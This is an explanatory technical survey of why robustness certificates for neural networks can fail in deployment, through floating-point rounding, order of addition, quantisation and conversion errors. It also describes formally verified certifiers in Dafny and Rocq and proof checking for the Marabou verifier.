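Some software uses auto-tuning, which means that just before running the network, it times several kernels on the actual hardware and keeps the fastest. According to *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024), Schlögl and colleagues identified auto-tuning in 2023 as the root cause of outputs that varied for the same input. For convolutions, the choice can switch between a plain loop, matrix multiplication, the Winograd method and a Fourier transform. The last two multiply combinations of pixels and weights instead of individual pixels and weights, so an error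 bound for the original sum of products doesn't cover them.

Tensor cores, the parts of Nvidia processors built for matrix multiplication, cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest number, and the number of digits they keep internally varies between generations. Murray's theorem assumes standard rounding after every operation, so it doesn't apply to tensor cores as it stands.

Machines also differ in how they treat extremely small numbers. Float32 can store numbers below about 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude, with reduced precision, but some systems replace them with zero. This would affect the two-weight network for which the GloRo code computed a Lipschitz constant of 0. For the input −0.5, its scores are −5.9 × 10⁻³⁹ and 5.9 × 10⁻³⁹, so the second class wins. If the machine replaces both scores with zero, they tie, and a program that breaks ties in favour of the first class picks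 that class instead. Ordinary networks have much larger scores. Murray extends the rounding theory to machines that replace these small numbers with zero by changing a few constants, but the extension has no machine-checked proof.

### A correct bound for the wrong order

The order in which a program adds numbers can make a careful verifier's result wrong, as the sum of 1, 1 and 2⁵³ in float64 shows. Just above 2⁵³, float64 can hold only every second whole number, so 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of them and rounds down to 2⁵³. A program that starts with 2⁵³ and adds the ones separately rounds down both times and gets 2⁵³, while one that adds the two ones first gets the exact answer, 2⁵³ + 2.

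*On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks* (Szász, 2026) compares these results with the bounds from interval arithmetic with outward rounding.

| Order of addition | Result in float64 | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 |
| (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ | 2⁵³ + 2 | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 |

The interval in the second row is correct for real arithmetic and nearly as tight as possible, but it excludes 2⁵³, the result a machine gets if it adds the numbers in the first order.

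*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's output in real arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain the output of the deployed network. Most verifiers that account for rounding errors do so only to achieve theoretical soundness.

Szász and colleagues prove two propositions about interval arithmetic. If the verifier uses the network's number format and performs the operations in the same order, its intervals contain the floating-point output. Rounding to nearest never gives a result below rounding down or above rounding up, so the network's value stays inside the interval at every step. If the order is unknown, the verifier's intervals can miss the output, as in the example. There are three ways to add three numbers and over 34 million ways to add ten.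 A neuron in the first layer of an MNIST network adds 784 products, so trying every order is impractical.

A verifier can avoid the problem with an error bound that holds for any order of addition, like the one in Murray's check, although the machine-checked part of Murray's proof covers only one order. For a plain sum of n numbers, *TAO* (2025) derives a bound of about (n − 1) × u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is 2⁻⁵³ for float64. For 1, 1 and 2⁵³ this is slightly more than 2, so the range around 2⁵³ + 2 includes both results in the table. Such a bound has to allow for the worst order even if the machine never uses it.

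Szász and colleagues tested ten verifier configurations on 100 MNIST images, using networks built to behave differently in different environments. All ten failed when the deployed network ran at a different precision from the one the verifier assumed, and all ten failed in the hardest case involving the order of addition. None of the configurations tested is therefore sound in practice. The results don't give an error rate for honestly trained networks, whose answers seldom depend on the last digits of a sum. As with the networks that Zombori and colleagues built, the risk comes mainly from models supplied by others. In this case, testing the model on the buyer's own computer might show nothing wrong, because the bad behaviour appears only on other machines.

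Szász reports that he has since developed two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, that account for the order of operations. In February 2026 the paper on them was still in preparation, and the slides announcing them give no certified rates.

### How much ordinary networks vary between machines

Networks that nobody has tampered with seem to vary much less. *ProCerDCL* (2026) compared robustness radii for the same inputs on two generations of Nvidia processor and found a correlation of 1.000. With Nvidia's TensorRT compiler, the radii were identical on all 200 inputs. The radii describe randomly sampled perturbations, so their agreement doesn't rule out differences at the rare inputs an attacker would search for, but it fits Murray's finding that rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny.

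Bugs in the software that runs a model may be a bigger problem than rounding. *Ekka* (2026) examined 70 reports of silent errors, which produce wrong or degraded output without a crash, in two programs for running language models. About 19% came purely from numerical precision. The rest came from mistakes in the framework, the code for a particular model or the kernels, which no allowance for rounding would cover. The proportions may differ for image classifiers.

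### Quantising a network after certifying it

Quantisation changes a network far more than a new processor does. It saves memory and power by storing weights and signals as small whole numbers, often eight bits long. The program divides each value by a step size and rounds to the nearest whole number, so the error is at most half a step for values within the available range. Values outside that range can have much larger errors. In an example from *Quantization with Guaranteed Floating-Point Neural Network Classifications* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2025), a value of 30 becomes 24.5 because the range ends there.

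A simplified version of another of their examples shows the effect on a certificate. For an input a, the first class scores ReLU(0.9a − 0.63) and the second class always scores 0.01. At a = 0.702 the first class scores 0.0018, so the second class wins. If a changes by up to 0.005, the first class can score at most 0.0063, so a certificate for a radius of 0.005 is true.

Suppose an engineer quantises the network to four bits, with steps of 1/15. The input becomes 11/15 and the weight 14/15. Their product is 0.684, which gives the first class a score of 0.054. This rounds to one whole step, 0.067, and the first class wins. At a = 0.698 the input becomes 10/15, the first score is 0, and the second class wins. The quantised network changes its answer within a distance of 0.004, so the certificate is false for it. Recomputing the Lipschitz constant from the quantised weights wouldn't help, because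 the rounded input jumps from 10/15 to 11/15 at a single point.

In *ProCerDCL*, simulated 8-bit quantisation changed the prediction for 2 of 400 unaltered inputs (0.5%). With only two cases, the true rate could be anywhere from under 0.1% to almost 2%. Certified images tend to have larger margins, so their predictions may change less often. Rare changes can still be serious. According to Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, an 8-bit version of the ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance network can predict paths more than 13 miles from those of the original.

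Quantisation can also break guarantees that depend on a network's architecture. Li, Leong and Chaffey (2026), in *Quantization Robustness of Monotone Operator Equilibrium Networks*, studied networks that compute their output by repeating a calculation until it converges. A condition on the weights guarantees this convergence. On MNIST, the calculation still converged after quantisation to five or more bits, but not to three or four. This guarantee concerns convergence rather than robustness, but layers designed to be 1-Lipschitz need a similar check, because rounding the entries of an orthogonal weight matrix generally leaves it no longer exactly orthogonal.

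Even a certifier that calculates with quantised numbers may not certify the quantised network. PANDA, the system in *Certified but Private* (2026), lets a company prove that its network passed a robustness check without revealing the weights. In the paper's tests, PANDA accepted every claim that the ordinary check accepted. But the paper states that acceptance doesn't establish the quantised network's robustness, because nobody has shown that the quantised check is numerically sound.

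### Carrying certificates over to a quantised network

A certificate for the original network can carry over to the quantised one if the quantisation error is bounded. If quantisation changes each score by at most η throughout the ball, it changes any margin by at most 2η. For the certificate to carry over, the original network's margin at x has to exceed L × ε + 2η. In the first worked example, where the margin is 3 and L × ε is 1.5, this allows an η of just under 0.75. The bound has to hold at every input in the ball, so measuring the error on test images isn't enough.

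*The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It* (2026) uses the same factor of two to decide which inputs to send to the original network, choosing those for which the quantised network's two highest scores are close together. On tasks where quantisation had noticeably lowered accuracy, sending a quarter of the inputs recovered 85% to 93% of the lost accuracy. The cut-off for how close the scores must be comes from sample data, so the method improves accuracy but doesn't guarantee any individual answer.

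Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's system tries a quantised network first but is guaranteed always to return the original network's class, so every certificate for the original also applies to the system. Their program CoMPAQt computes an upper limit, over all possible inputs, on how confident the quantised network can be while disagreeing with the original. When the quantised network's confidence is above that limit, its answer must match the original's. Otherwise the system tries a more precise version. On average, the system uses 3.8 times less computation than the original network.

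A version that uses only low-precision networks matched the original on 99.994% of test inputs, but it can't support certificates because an attacker may find one of the exceptions. The full method's guarantee still needs an allowance for floating-point rounding in the original network, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define with real numbers. Their experiments cover MNIST, tabular data and ACAS Xu, and it is not yet clear whether the method can handle larger image networks. *Towards Bit Level Dominance Preserving Quantization of Neural Classifiers* (2025) also aims to preserve the winning class, by finding the minimum precision needed.

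### Converted files and training mode

The implementation gap that Cordeiro and colleagues describe also includes errors in converting models between frameworks. *Scalpel* (2025) tested software for running neural networks in cars and found that converting models from other frameworks could mismatch their parameters, causing inconsistent or "not a number" outputs. A vague file format makes such errors more likely. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the documentation for the ONNX format describes convolution in one sentence, without a proper mathematical definition.

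In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues converted networks from the yearly verification competition to C code and reran the counterexamples that a verifier had found for 208 properties. For two of those properties, none of the counterexamples still worked. Conversion could also introduce a counterexample where there was none, which would be harder to notice because there would be no known input to rerun.

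A network left in training mode is also a different function from the one in the certificate. During training, dropout switches off neurons at random, and batch normalisation subtracts the average of the current batch instead of a stored one. If a neuron has the value 0.5 and the stored average is 0.2, the layer outputs 0.3. In training mode, with a batch whose average is 0.8, it outputs −0.3, which a ReLU turns into 0. The answer for one image then depends on the other images in the batch, so a certificate about that image alone can't be valid. There seems to be no published case of this mistake changing a VRA. An engineer can test for it easily by classifying an image alone and then in several different batches. The scores should differ only in their last digits, because of rounding.

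Comparing the scores of the certified file and the deployed model on the whole test set also catches most gross conversion errors. If the two disagree on the class of a certified image, that certificate shouldn't count towards the deployed model's VRA. A retrained model needs a new VRA. Cordeiro and colleagues cite a 2.9% difference in accuracy when researchers repeated the same training run on different platforms.

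### Fixing the environment

An engineer can remove much of the variation by fixing the processor model, the software versions, the batch size and the choice of kernels. *EigenAI* (2026) concludes that repeatable results require a single processor architecture, and warns that the PyTorch and TensorFlow settings for repeatability cover only some operations. Much of the recent work on repeatable inference concerns language models. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), for example, deals with models spread over varying numbers of processors.

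Repeatability alone doesn't make a certificate sound. If a machine returns 2⁵³ for the sum above every time, a verifier whose interval contains only 2⁵³ + 2 is still wrong. The verifier has to add in the same order as the machine or use a bound that holds for any order. Fixing the environment makes the first option possible if the engineer can find out what order the kernels use. A software update can then invalidate the certificates.

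### Using whole numbers

Adding whole numbers is exact, so the order doesn't matter unless the total overflows. With 8-bit signals of at most 255 and 8-bit weights of magnitude at most 128, a sum of 784 products can't exceed 25.6 million, which easily fits in a 32-bit integer. A network that uses only such arithmetic computes the same function on every machine that implements the arithmetic correctly.

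The verifier then has to analyse that function, including its rounding steps. In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas translate the exact behaviour of the whole-number network into a mixed-integer program. This is harder than verifying an ordinary network because each neuron becomes a staircase, with 256 straight pieces for an 8-bit ReLU instead of the usual two. It is also worth checking that a "quantised" network uses only whole numbers, because in the common scheme that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen describe, the program still adds the constant terms in floating-point arithmetic.

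If a network has very few inputs, the tester can skip the mathematical analysis and run the deployed program on every possible input. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) proposes rounding the inputs to make this possible. Two 8-bit inputs have 65,536 combinations, which takes moments to check. The result is exact for the machine that ran the test, whatever arithmetic it uses. Images have too many pixels for this method. Even if each pixel of an MNIST image can change by only one brightness step up or down, there are about 3⁷⁸⁴ images to try.

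### Verifying the program that runs

Software verifiers, which analyse a program's source code, can in principle certify the implementation itself, including the order of its operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 450 problems whose property holds ("safe") and 462 with a counterexample ("unsafe"). A wrong "safe" verdict amounts to a false certificate, and a wrong "unsafe" verdict to a false alarm.

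| Verifier | "Safe", correct | "Safe", wrong | "Unsafe", correct | "Unsafe", wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2LS | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| CBMC | 66 | 0 | 305 | 121 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 0 | 86 | 0 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 10 | 25 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 0 | 71 | 82 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 0 | 27 | 12 |

Only PeSCo was unsound in this test. All ten of its wrong "safe" verdicts were on networks made from logical formulas, and it gave no correct verdict on those networks. Pinaka and UAutomizer, like CBMC, gave false alarms but no false certificates. ESBMC made no errors and proved the most properties, but that was still only 17% of the 450 that hold. (Manino and colleagues help to develop ESBMC, though they ran it without changes.)

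Manino and colleagues repeated the test on the 180 problems that call mathematical functions such as the exponential, this time including the source code of MUSL, a widely used C library. This removed almost all the wrong verdicts of CBMC and Pinaka. CPAchecker and PeSCo gave more verdicts than before, but most of those were wrong.

Network size is the biggest obstacle to software verification. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts for 42% of the problems about single layers but for less than 10% in every category of complete networks. In one category, networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and at most 24 neurons per layer, ESBMC solved 16 of 108 problems. For layers wider than four neurons, it found counterexamples but never proved a network safe. Software verification therefore can't yet support a VRA for networks of the usual size.

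A proof about C code covers the deployed program only if the compiler preserves the order of operations. Some "fast math" settings let the compiler rearrange sums, so the engineer has to switch them off or verify the compiled program.

A tool's results can also change from one version to the next. Manino and colleagues ran nine yearly versions of ESBMC on their benchmark. The 2023 version gave 295 wrong verdicts, many of them "safe", because of an error in an unrelated proof method that the developers discovered only when an earlier edition of the benchmark appeared. The 2024 version gave none. The 2025 version solved 231 problems, more than any other recent version, but gave ten wrong verdicts. The 2026 version gave no wrong verdicts but solved only 114 problems.

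## Proving the certifier's code correct

Software verifiers fail on networks of ordinary size because the proof gets harder as the network grows. A Lipschitz certifier is easier to verify because its code consists of the same few loops whatever the network's size, so one proof about the code covers every network it certifies. Tobler and colleagues wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with its own verifier, and proved that whenever the program issues a certificate, the network is robust in real arithmetic.

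### What Dafny proves about a program

A Dafny programmer writes down, next to each piece of code, what it should achieve. A precondition states what must be true when the code starts, and a postcondition states what must be true when it finishes. Dafny then tries to prove the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. It translates the problem into logical formulas and uses a solver, usually Z3, to check whether any such input could violate the postcondition. If the solver shows that none can, the postcondition is proved. If it finds a possible violation or stops without an answer, the programmer has to correct the code, correct the conditions or add intermediate steps to the proof. Dafny also checks that the program never divides by zero or reads past the end of an array.

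Nobody knows in advance how many rounds a loop will run, so to prove it correct the programmer supplies a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the first round and that every round preserves. For example, the certifier computes square roots with Heron's method, whose precondition is x ≥ 0 and whose postcondition is that the result r is at least √x. The invariant is also r ≥ √x. It holds at the start, where r is 1 if x is below 1 and x otherwise. Each round replaces r with the average of r and x/r, which is never below the square root of their product, √x, so the invariant still holds.

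Code that calls a routine can rely only on the routine's postcondition. In the introductory guide to Dafny, the postcondition of an absolute-value routine is only that the result is not negative. A routine that always returned 0 would satisfy this too, so Dafny can't prove that the result for 3 is 3. Similarly, a square-root routine that returned x + 1 would satisfy the postcondition r ≥ √x, where r is the result. The proofs about the certifier show that its bounds are safe, but not that they are tight.

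Proving a program correct takes about ten times as much work as writing it, judging by an operating-system kernel that Tobler and colleagues cite. That is practical for a program that needs only matrix products, square roots and one comparison per class. But verifiers such as Marabou are large libraries that run on several platforms, and in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues consider directly proving such a program correct "close to infeasible".

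### The formal statement of robustness

The specification defines a network as a list of matrices whose sizes fit together. To apply the network, it multiplies the input by each matrix in turn and applies ReLU after every matrix except the last. Robustness is defined as usual, with distance measured in the ℓ2 norm. If two scores tie, the class with the lower number wins. The choice of tie rule can't affect a certificate, because the check passes only if the predicted class scores strictly higher than every other class throughout the ball.

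The program that issues certificates never sees the input. It receives the scores y, the radius ε and a table with one Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. Its postcondition is as follows:

If the program answers "certified", then for every network N for which the constants in the table are valid, every input x with N(x) = y is robust within ε.

This implication runs in only one direction, so a program that never certified anything would satisfy it. The proof therefore establishes soundness, and only experiments can show whether the certifier is useful. Because of the proviso about the table, the postcondition guarantees nothing if someone supplies constants computed for a different network.

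### From norm bounds to a certificate

The program works in two stages. It first computes the table, which it needs to do only once per network. For each pair of classes, it starts with the length of the difference between their two rows in the last matrix. It then moves back through the network, multiplying this length by an upper bound on each layer's spectral norm. In the first worked example, with a row difference of length 2 and hidden layers of norm 2 and 1.25, the running product r goes from 2 to 2.5 to 5.

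The invariant of this loop is that r is a valid Lipschitz constant for the part of the network from the current layer to the end. Tobler and colleagues showed that each round preserves it by proving a lemma, an intermediate result that Dafny uses in the proof but doesn't compile into running code. Suppose r is valid for the later layers, and s is at least the spectral norm of the layer before them. Two inputs at distance d are at most s × d apart after that layer, since ReLU can't move them further apart. Their margins then differ by at most r × s × d, so r × s is valid for the part of the network that includes that layer. The lemma also requires r ≥ 0, because multiplying an inequality by a negative number would reverse it.

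The second stage runs once per output. The program subtracts each other class's score from the predicted class's score, and certifies the output only if every difference is greater than L × ε. This comparison is easy to get backwards, and the paper's explanation of the code does so by requiring the difference to be less than L × ε. If the code had contained the same mistake, Dafny could not have proved the postcondition.

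The program computes the norm bounds by Gram iteration. In each round, it divides the product by an upper bound on the product's Frobenius norm and then cuts off surplus digits. Cutting off digits can make the norm smaller and the bound unsafe.

For example, a layer with the single weight 3 has a spectral norm of 3, and its first product is 9. Suppose the program divides 9 by a bound of 9.01, gets 0.99889 and keeps only two decimal places, 0.99. Reversing the steps gives √(9.01 × 0.99), or 2.987, which is less than the true norm. The program therefore also stores an upper bound on the part it cut off, here 0.0089, and adds it before taking the root, which gives √(9.01 × 0.9989), just above 3. The same correction works for matrices because the norm of a matrix is at most the norm of the shortened matrix plus the norm of what was cut off. The program applies the correction in every round, from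 the last back to the first.

Dafny also checked a shortcut in the matrix product. The product of a matrix's transpose with the matrix is symmetric, so the program computes only half of the entries and copies the rest. Shortcuts like this often introduce errors, but Dafny proved that this one returns the same matrix as the textbook definition.

### How the specification excludes the earlier flaws

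Each of the three flaws in the GloRo code conflicts with a particular line of this specification.

The norm routine's postcondition is that its result is at least the spectral norm, which rules out the low estimates that occurred for small weights. The routine that builds the table has this as a precondition, so Dafny rejects any call that passes it an estimate without this guarantee. Power iteration would fail even without the bug, because it approaches the norm from below.

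The bug came from the 10⁻⁹ that the GloRo code adds to avoid dividing by zero. Dafny also requires the programmer to rule out division by zero, but Tobler and colleagues' program does this by checking whether the matrix is all zeros and dividing by 1 if it is. The program also stores each divisor and multiplies by it again at the end, so the divisor's exact value doesn't matter. The GloRo code underestimated the small example network's true constant of 2 × 10⁻⁵, while the verified program returns about 2.002 × 10⁻⁵.

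The postcondition of the final check excludes the error with tied scores. The verified program skips only the predicted class, not every class with the same score. If all scores are equal, the difference is 0, which is never greater than L × ε, and the program refuses to certify. (It refuses even at ε = 0, where every input is trivially robust, but this does no harm.)

The specification rules out the Lipschitz constant of 0 for extremely small weights by defining a vector as a list of real numbers. Dafny compiles these to exact fractions, so the square of 1.18 × 10⁻³⁸ stays above zero. The verified program's bound for that network, 7.3 × 10⁻¹², satisfies the postcondition but is much too large because of the square-root routine. For a number this close to zero, the routine starts at 1 and roughly halves its guess in every round. It stops once a round changes the guess by no more than 10⁻¹¹,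 which happens after 37 halvings, at 2⁻³⁷.

### What the verified program certified

Tobler and colleagues applied the program to three networks they had trained with the GloRo method. For each network, the table compares the program's VRA with the VRA from the unverified GloRo code.

| Network and ℓ2 radius | Hidden layers | Accuracy (%) | Certified rate (%) | VRA (%) | VRA, GloRo code (%) | Time for the constants |
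|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8 | 98.4 | 95.74 | 95.40 | 95.41 | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 12 | 89.1 | 83.65 | 79.54 | 79.57 | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 8 | 57.7 | 46.12 | 35.95 | 36.17 | 19 hours |

The small differences in VRA show that a program can be both provably sound and useful. On MNIST, the certified rate is 1.72 percentage points below the share of images that withstood attack, so at most 172 of the 10,000 images can be robust without having a certificate. The certified rate stops rising after 11 rounds of Gram iteration, so more rounds wouldn't help.

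Checking one output takes 8 milliseconds, including the time to read the scores and print the answer, regardless of the network's size.

The low figure for CIFAR-10 comes from the network rather than the proof. Leading Lipschitz networks reach a VRA of 78.1% at the same radius, but they use convolutional layers, which the specification doesn't cover. Tobler and colleagues suspect that dense ReLU networks lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this task. Still, their 35.95% is about 9 points above the best earlier VRA they know of from a formally verified method, and that earlier result was for a smaller radius of 0.1.

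The specification also leaves out constant terms, known as biases, which most networks have. Tobler and colleagues expect these to be easy to add, because they cancel when one subtracts the outputs for two inputs. Until someone adds them, the theorem doesn't apply to networks with biases. It therefore doesn't cover the networks Murray altered by adding a large constant to every neuron in a layer, even in real arithmetic, although the mathematical argument works for them.

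### What the proof takes for granted

The trusted base of the Dafny certifier includes three mathematical facts that Tobler and colleagues entered as axioms, which Dafny accepts without proof. One is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the dot product of two vectors by the product of their lengths. The other two are the facts about matrix norms that ensure Gram iteration gives an upper bound. All three are in standard textbooks.

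The specification describes the square root and the spectral norm only by their properties, and Dafny assumes that numbers with these properties exist. These two further assumptions are easier to miss because they look like definitions. The paper also uses Weyl's inequality to justify the correction for cut-off digits, but does not say whether Dafny proves the inequality or assumes it. A reader can find out by searching the published code, *Artifact accompanying the paper "A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks"* (2025), for lemmas without proofs and for "assume" statements, which Dafny treats as true.

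The trusted base also includes the tools. Dafny translates a program for an intermediate tool called Boogie, which passes the formulas to Z3. Dafny then compiles the program to a language such as C# or Java. An error in the translation or in Z3 could cause Dafny to accept a false claim, and an error in the compiler could produce a program that differs from the one Dafny checked. The release notes for version 4.6.0, reproduced in Softpedia's *Dafny Changelog* (2024), list a fix for one such error, a soundness bug affecting statements that compare a program's memory at two different times. A numerical program like this one is unlikely to need such statements.

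No proof covers the file that the program reads the weights from. Dafny's types ensure that the matrix sizes fit together, so a missing layer will often cause an error. But a file saved a few hours earlier in the same training run has the right sizes, so the program would accept it even though it is out of date. The program would then compute Lipschitz constants for a different network from the one that produced the scores. An engineer can catch this by using the weights in the file to compute the scores of a few images and comparing them with the scores that the certifier receives.

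Finally, the certifier treats those scores as exact, although the network that produced them rounds. Murray's counterexamples to its certificates exploit this assumption.

### How a wrong specification can void the proof

Dafny proves that the code meets the specification, so it can't detect a specification that describes the wrong thing. For example, the specification starts at the network's first matrix. If a product standardises the pixels before this matrix is applied, the proof is still correct, but ε is in standardised units rather than original pixel units.

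Contradictory assumptions do more damage because they make every statement provable. Dafny's developers (2023) give the example of a search routine that someone has specified but not yet written. Its postcondition requires the returned position to be strictly between a start and an end. If a program calls it with a start of 0 and an end of 1, no such whole number exists, so Dafny will accept any claim about the result, including false ones.

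A small mistake in the certifier could have the same effect. The specification describes √x as a number r ≥ 0 with r × r = x, provided that x is not negative. Without this condition, it would imply that −1 has a real square root, which is false, so a program that certified every input could be proved sound. The solver might also never derive the contradiction, and the proofs would then look normal.

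Dafny can warn about some proofs that succeed only because their assumptions contradict each other. When Z3 completes a proof, it can list the assumptions and claims it used. If the claim being proved is missing from the list, the assumptions alone must have been contradictory. This check adds about 30% to the proof time, and it can miss a contradiction because Z3's list may include items the proof didn't need. *Static coverage in deductive software verification* describes how the same information also reveals code that the specification doesn't constrain. A cruder test is to have Dafny try to prove that 1 equals 2 at the end of each important routine. If it succeeds, something is wrong with the assumptions.

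None of these tests can detect a radius in the wrong units if the specification is internally consistent. Someone has to read the specification and compare it with the system in use. This is much easier than checking the whole program, because the definition of robustness and the functions it depends on fill about two pages.

### A proved theory with an unproved program

Murray made the opposite choice for the certifier that accounts for rounding in the network. The theory was proved in Rocq, a proof assistant in which people build proofs step by step and a small program checks each step. The certifier is a separate program of about 2,000 lines of Python, and no proof connects it to the theory.

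The Rocq proof covers results that the Dafny proof leaves out, including the bound on rounding errors throughout the ball, the overflow checks and the float64 version of Gram iteration. It also allows biases. Its assumptions are easy to inspect because Rocq can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Murray's theorems depend on at most sixteen axioms. Ten concern the spectral norm (its existence and nine standard properties), and six come from Rocq's standard library.

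These axioms need the same care as those in Dafny. One of them states that if the absolute value of every entry of a matrix A is at most the corresponding entry of B, then the norm of A is at most the norm of B. If Murray had left out the absolute value, the axiom would apply to the one-entry matrices −5 and 0, and would imply that the norm of −5, which is 5, is at most 0. Any statement in the development could then be proved from this contradiction, even a false one.

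Murray used the AI tools Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout the research, including to develop the Rocq proofs and write the Python program. This matters little for the proofs, since Rocq checks each step regardless of who wrote it. Rocq can't check whether the definitions, axioms and final theorems express the intended mathematics, and Murray reviewed these personally. The Python program has no comparable protection, because Rocq would not detect an error in it.

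Murray tested the program instead. Its real-arithmetic part exactly reproduced the outputs of the Dafny certifier on the three image networks. This is good evidence that the ordinary calculation is correct, but the comparison might miss an error that occurs only in rare cases. For example, it would probably have missed the GloRo code's mistake with tied scores, because test images hardly ever produce exact ties. The parts that handle rounding have no verified program to compare with, so Murray relied on a careful audit and on the known false certificates, all of which the program rejected.

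| What has to be correct | Dafny certifier | Murray's certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical theory | Dafny proves it from axioms | Rocq proves it from axioms |
| Certifier's code | Dafny proves it | Tests and an audit support it |
| Certifier's arithmetic | Exact fractions | Fractions, and float64 with a proved error bound |
| Rounding in the network | Not covered | Covered for standard floating-point rounding |
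| Biases | Not covered | Covered |
| Tools to trust | Dafny, Boogie, Z3, the compiler | Rocq, Python and its numerical libraries |
| Time to bound the CIFAR-10 norms | 19 hours | 19.5 seconds |

The better choice depends on where the network comes from. For a network that the user trained and runs in float32, programming errors are probably a larger risk than rounding, since Murray's attacks produced no false certificates through rounding at the standard radii. The Dafny certifier removes the risk of programming errors from the central calculation. For a network from an unknown source, rounding errors may be large enough to produce false certificates for ordinary test images, and only Murray's check accounts for them.

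Murray suggests closing the gap by generating the program automatically from the Rocq development, but nobody has done this yet. Until then, for a network without biases, the two certifiers can be checked against each other. Murray's Python program makes the same comparison as the Dafny program but first subtracts an allowance for rounding from the margin, so it is always stricter. Every image it certifies should therefore pass the Dafny program, except possibly in borderline cases where the programs' norm bounds differ in the eleventh digit. Any other image that only the Python program certifies points to an error in one of the programs or in the files they read.

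## Checking each answer, or proving the bounding rules once

Tobler and colleagues could prove their whole certifier correct because it is a short program. Verifiers such as Marabou and α,β-CROWN are too large for that, so researchers try to prove something smaller correct. In one approach, the verifier outputs a proof with each "robust" answer, and a small separate program checks the proof. The other approach proves that the rules the verifier uses to bound each layer are sound for every network, without proving the verifier's code correct.

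### Multipliers as a proof

Marabou answers "robust" if no values satisfy all the constraints that describe a counterexample. Finding this out can take a solver a long time, but the evidence for it can be very short. Take three constraints on two numbers:

x + 2y ≥ 4, x ≤ 1, y ≤ 1.

Multiplying the first constraint by 1, the second by 1 and the third by 2, and adding them up, gives

(x + 2y − 4) + (1 − x) + 2 × (1 − y) = −1.

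If x and y satisfied the constraints, none of the brackets would be negative, so the sum could not be −1. The multipliers 1, 1 and 2 therefore prove that there is no solution, and checking them takes a few lines of arithmetic. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist for every set of linear constraints of this kind that has no solution.

ReLU is not linear, but it is linear on each side of zero, so the verifier splits the problem at a ReLU and treats the two cases separately. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give a small example. The inputs are x₁, between 2 and 3, and x₂, between −1 and 1. The first neuron computes f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the second computes the output, ReLU(−2f₁). The property is that the output never lies between 0.25 and 0.5. To prove it, the verifier assumes that the output does lie there and derives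 a contradiction in every case:

- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But x₁ − x₂ is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, the output is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, the second neuron's input is at least 0. But that input equals −2 × (x₁ − x₂), which is at most −2.

For the last case, the proof lists the multipliers −2, 1, 0, −2 and 0, one for each of the five equations that describe the network. Multiplying each equation by its multiplier and adding the results gives one equation, in which the second neuron's input equals −2x₁ + 2x₂. The checker then inserts the bounds on x₁ and x₂ and finds the contradiction.

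The cases form a tree, and the checker goes through it from the top. At each branching, it confirms that the two cases cover both states of a ReLU in the problem. At each leaf, it confirms that the multipliers produce a contradiction. The checker needs no solver and no strategy for choosing splits, so it can be much simpler than the verifier.

A verifier also tightens the ranges of its variables as it runs, often thousands of times, and storing a separate proof for every step would use too much memory. Isac and colleagues keep only two sets of multipliers per variable, one for its current lower bound and one for its upper bound, and update them when a bound changes. Some tightenings follow from the ReLU itself, and multipliers alone can't justify them. For example, if a ReLU's output is at most 5, so is its input. The proof records each such step as a lemma, and the checker accepts only lemmas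 of certain agreed forms.

### Errors in Marabou's proofs

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou and tested it on 45 ACAS Xu aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with 300 ReLUs, checking four properties per network. Marabou reported that 113 of the 180 properties hold. Its proofs had over 1.46 million leaves in total, or about 13,000 per property. Producing them made Marabou 5.7% slower on average. Checking a proof took 66.5% less time on average than finding the answer.

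The check failed at 77 leaves across 16 properties. Isac and colleagues gave these leaves to cvc5, a general-purpose solver with more reliable arithmetic, which took under 20 seconds per leaf to confirm that none had a solution. So Marabou's answers were right and only some of its proofs were wrong, probably because of rounding. When a proof fails in a VRA calculation, the safe choice is to count the image as not certified. Applying that rule here without cvc5's confirmation would have lowered the count of certified properties from 113 to 97.

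The proofs don't cover everything Marabou does. It simplifies each problem before proof production starts, so the checker would miss an error in that step. Isac and colleagues also switched off some of Marabou's methods for tightening bounds, because these could not yet produce proofs. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production still supported only some of the tool's features.

### A checker with its own proof

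Marabou's first checker was a C++ program that had not been proved correct and used floating-point arithmetic, so its results could be wrong. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) replaced it with Imarabou, which is written in Imandra. Imandra uses exact arithmetic and lets users both run a program and prove theorems about it.

Imarabou's developers proved that valid multipliers rule out a solution, that splitting a ReLU into its two states covers every case, and that all eight forms of lemma Marabou uses are true. They left to later work a theorem about the whole program, which would state that the property holds whenever Imarabou accepts a complete proof tree.

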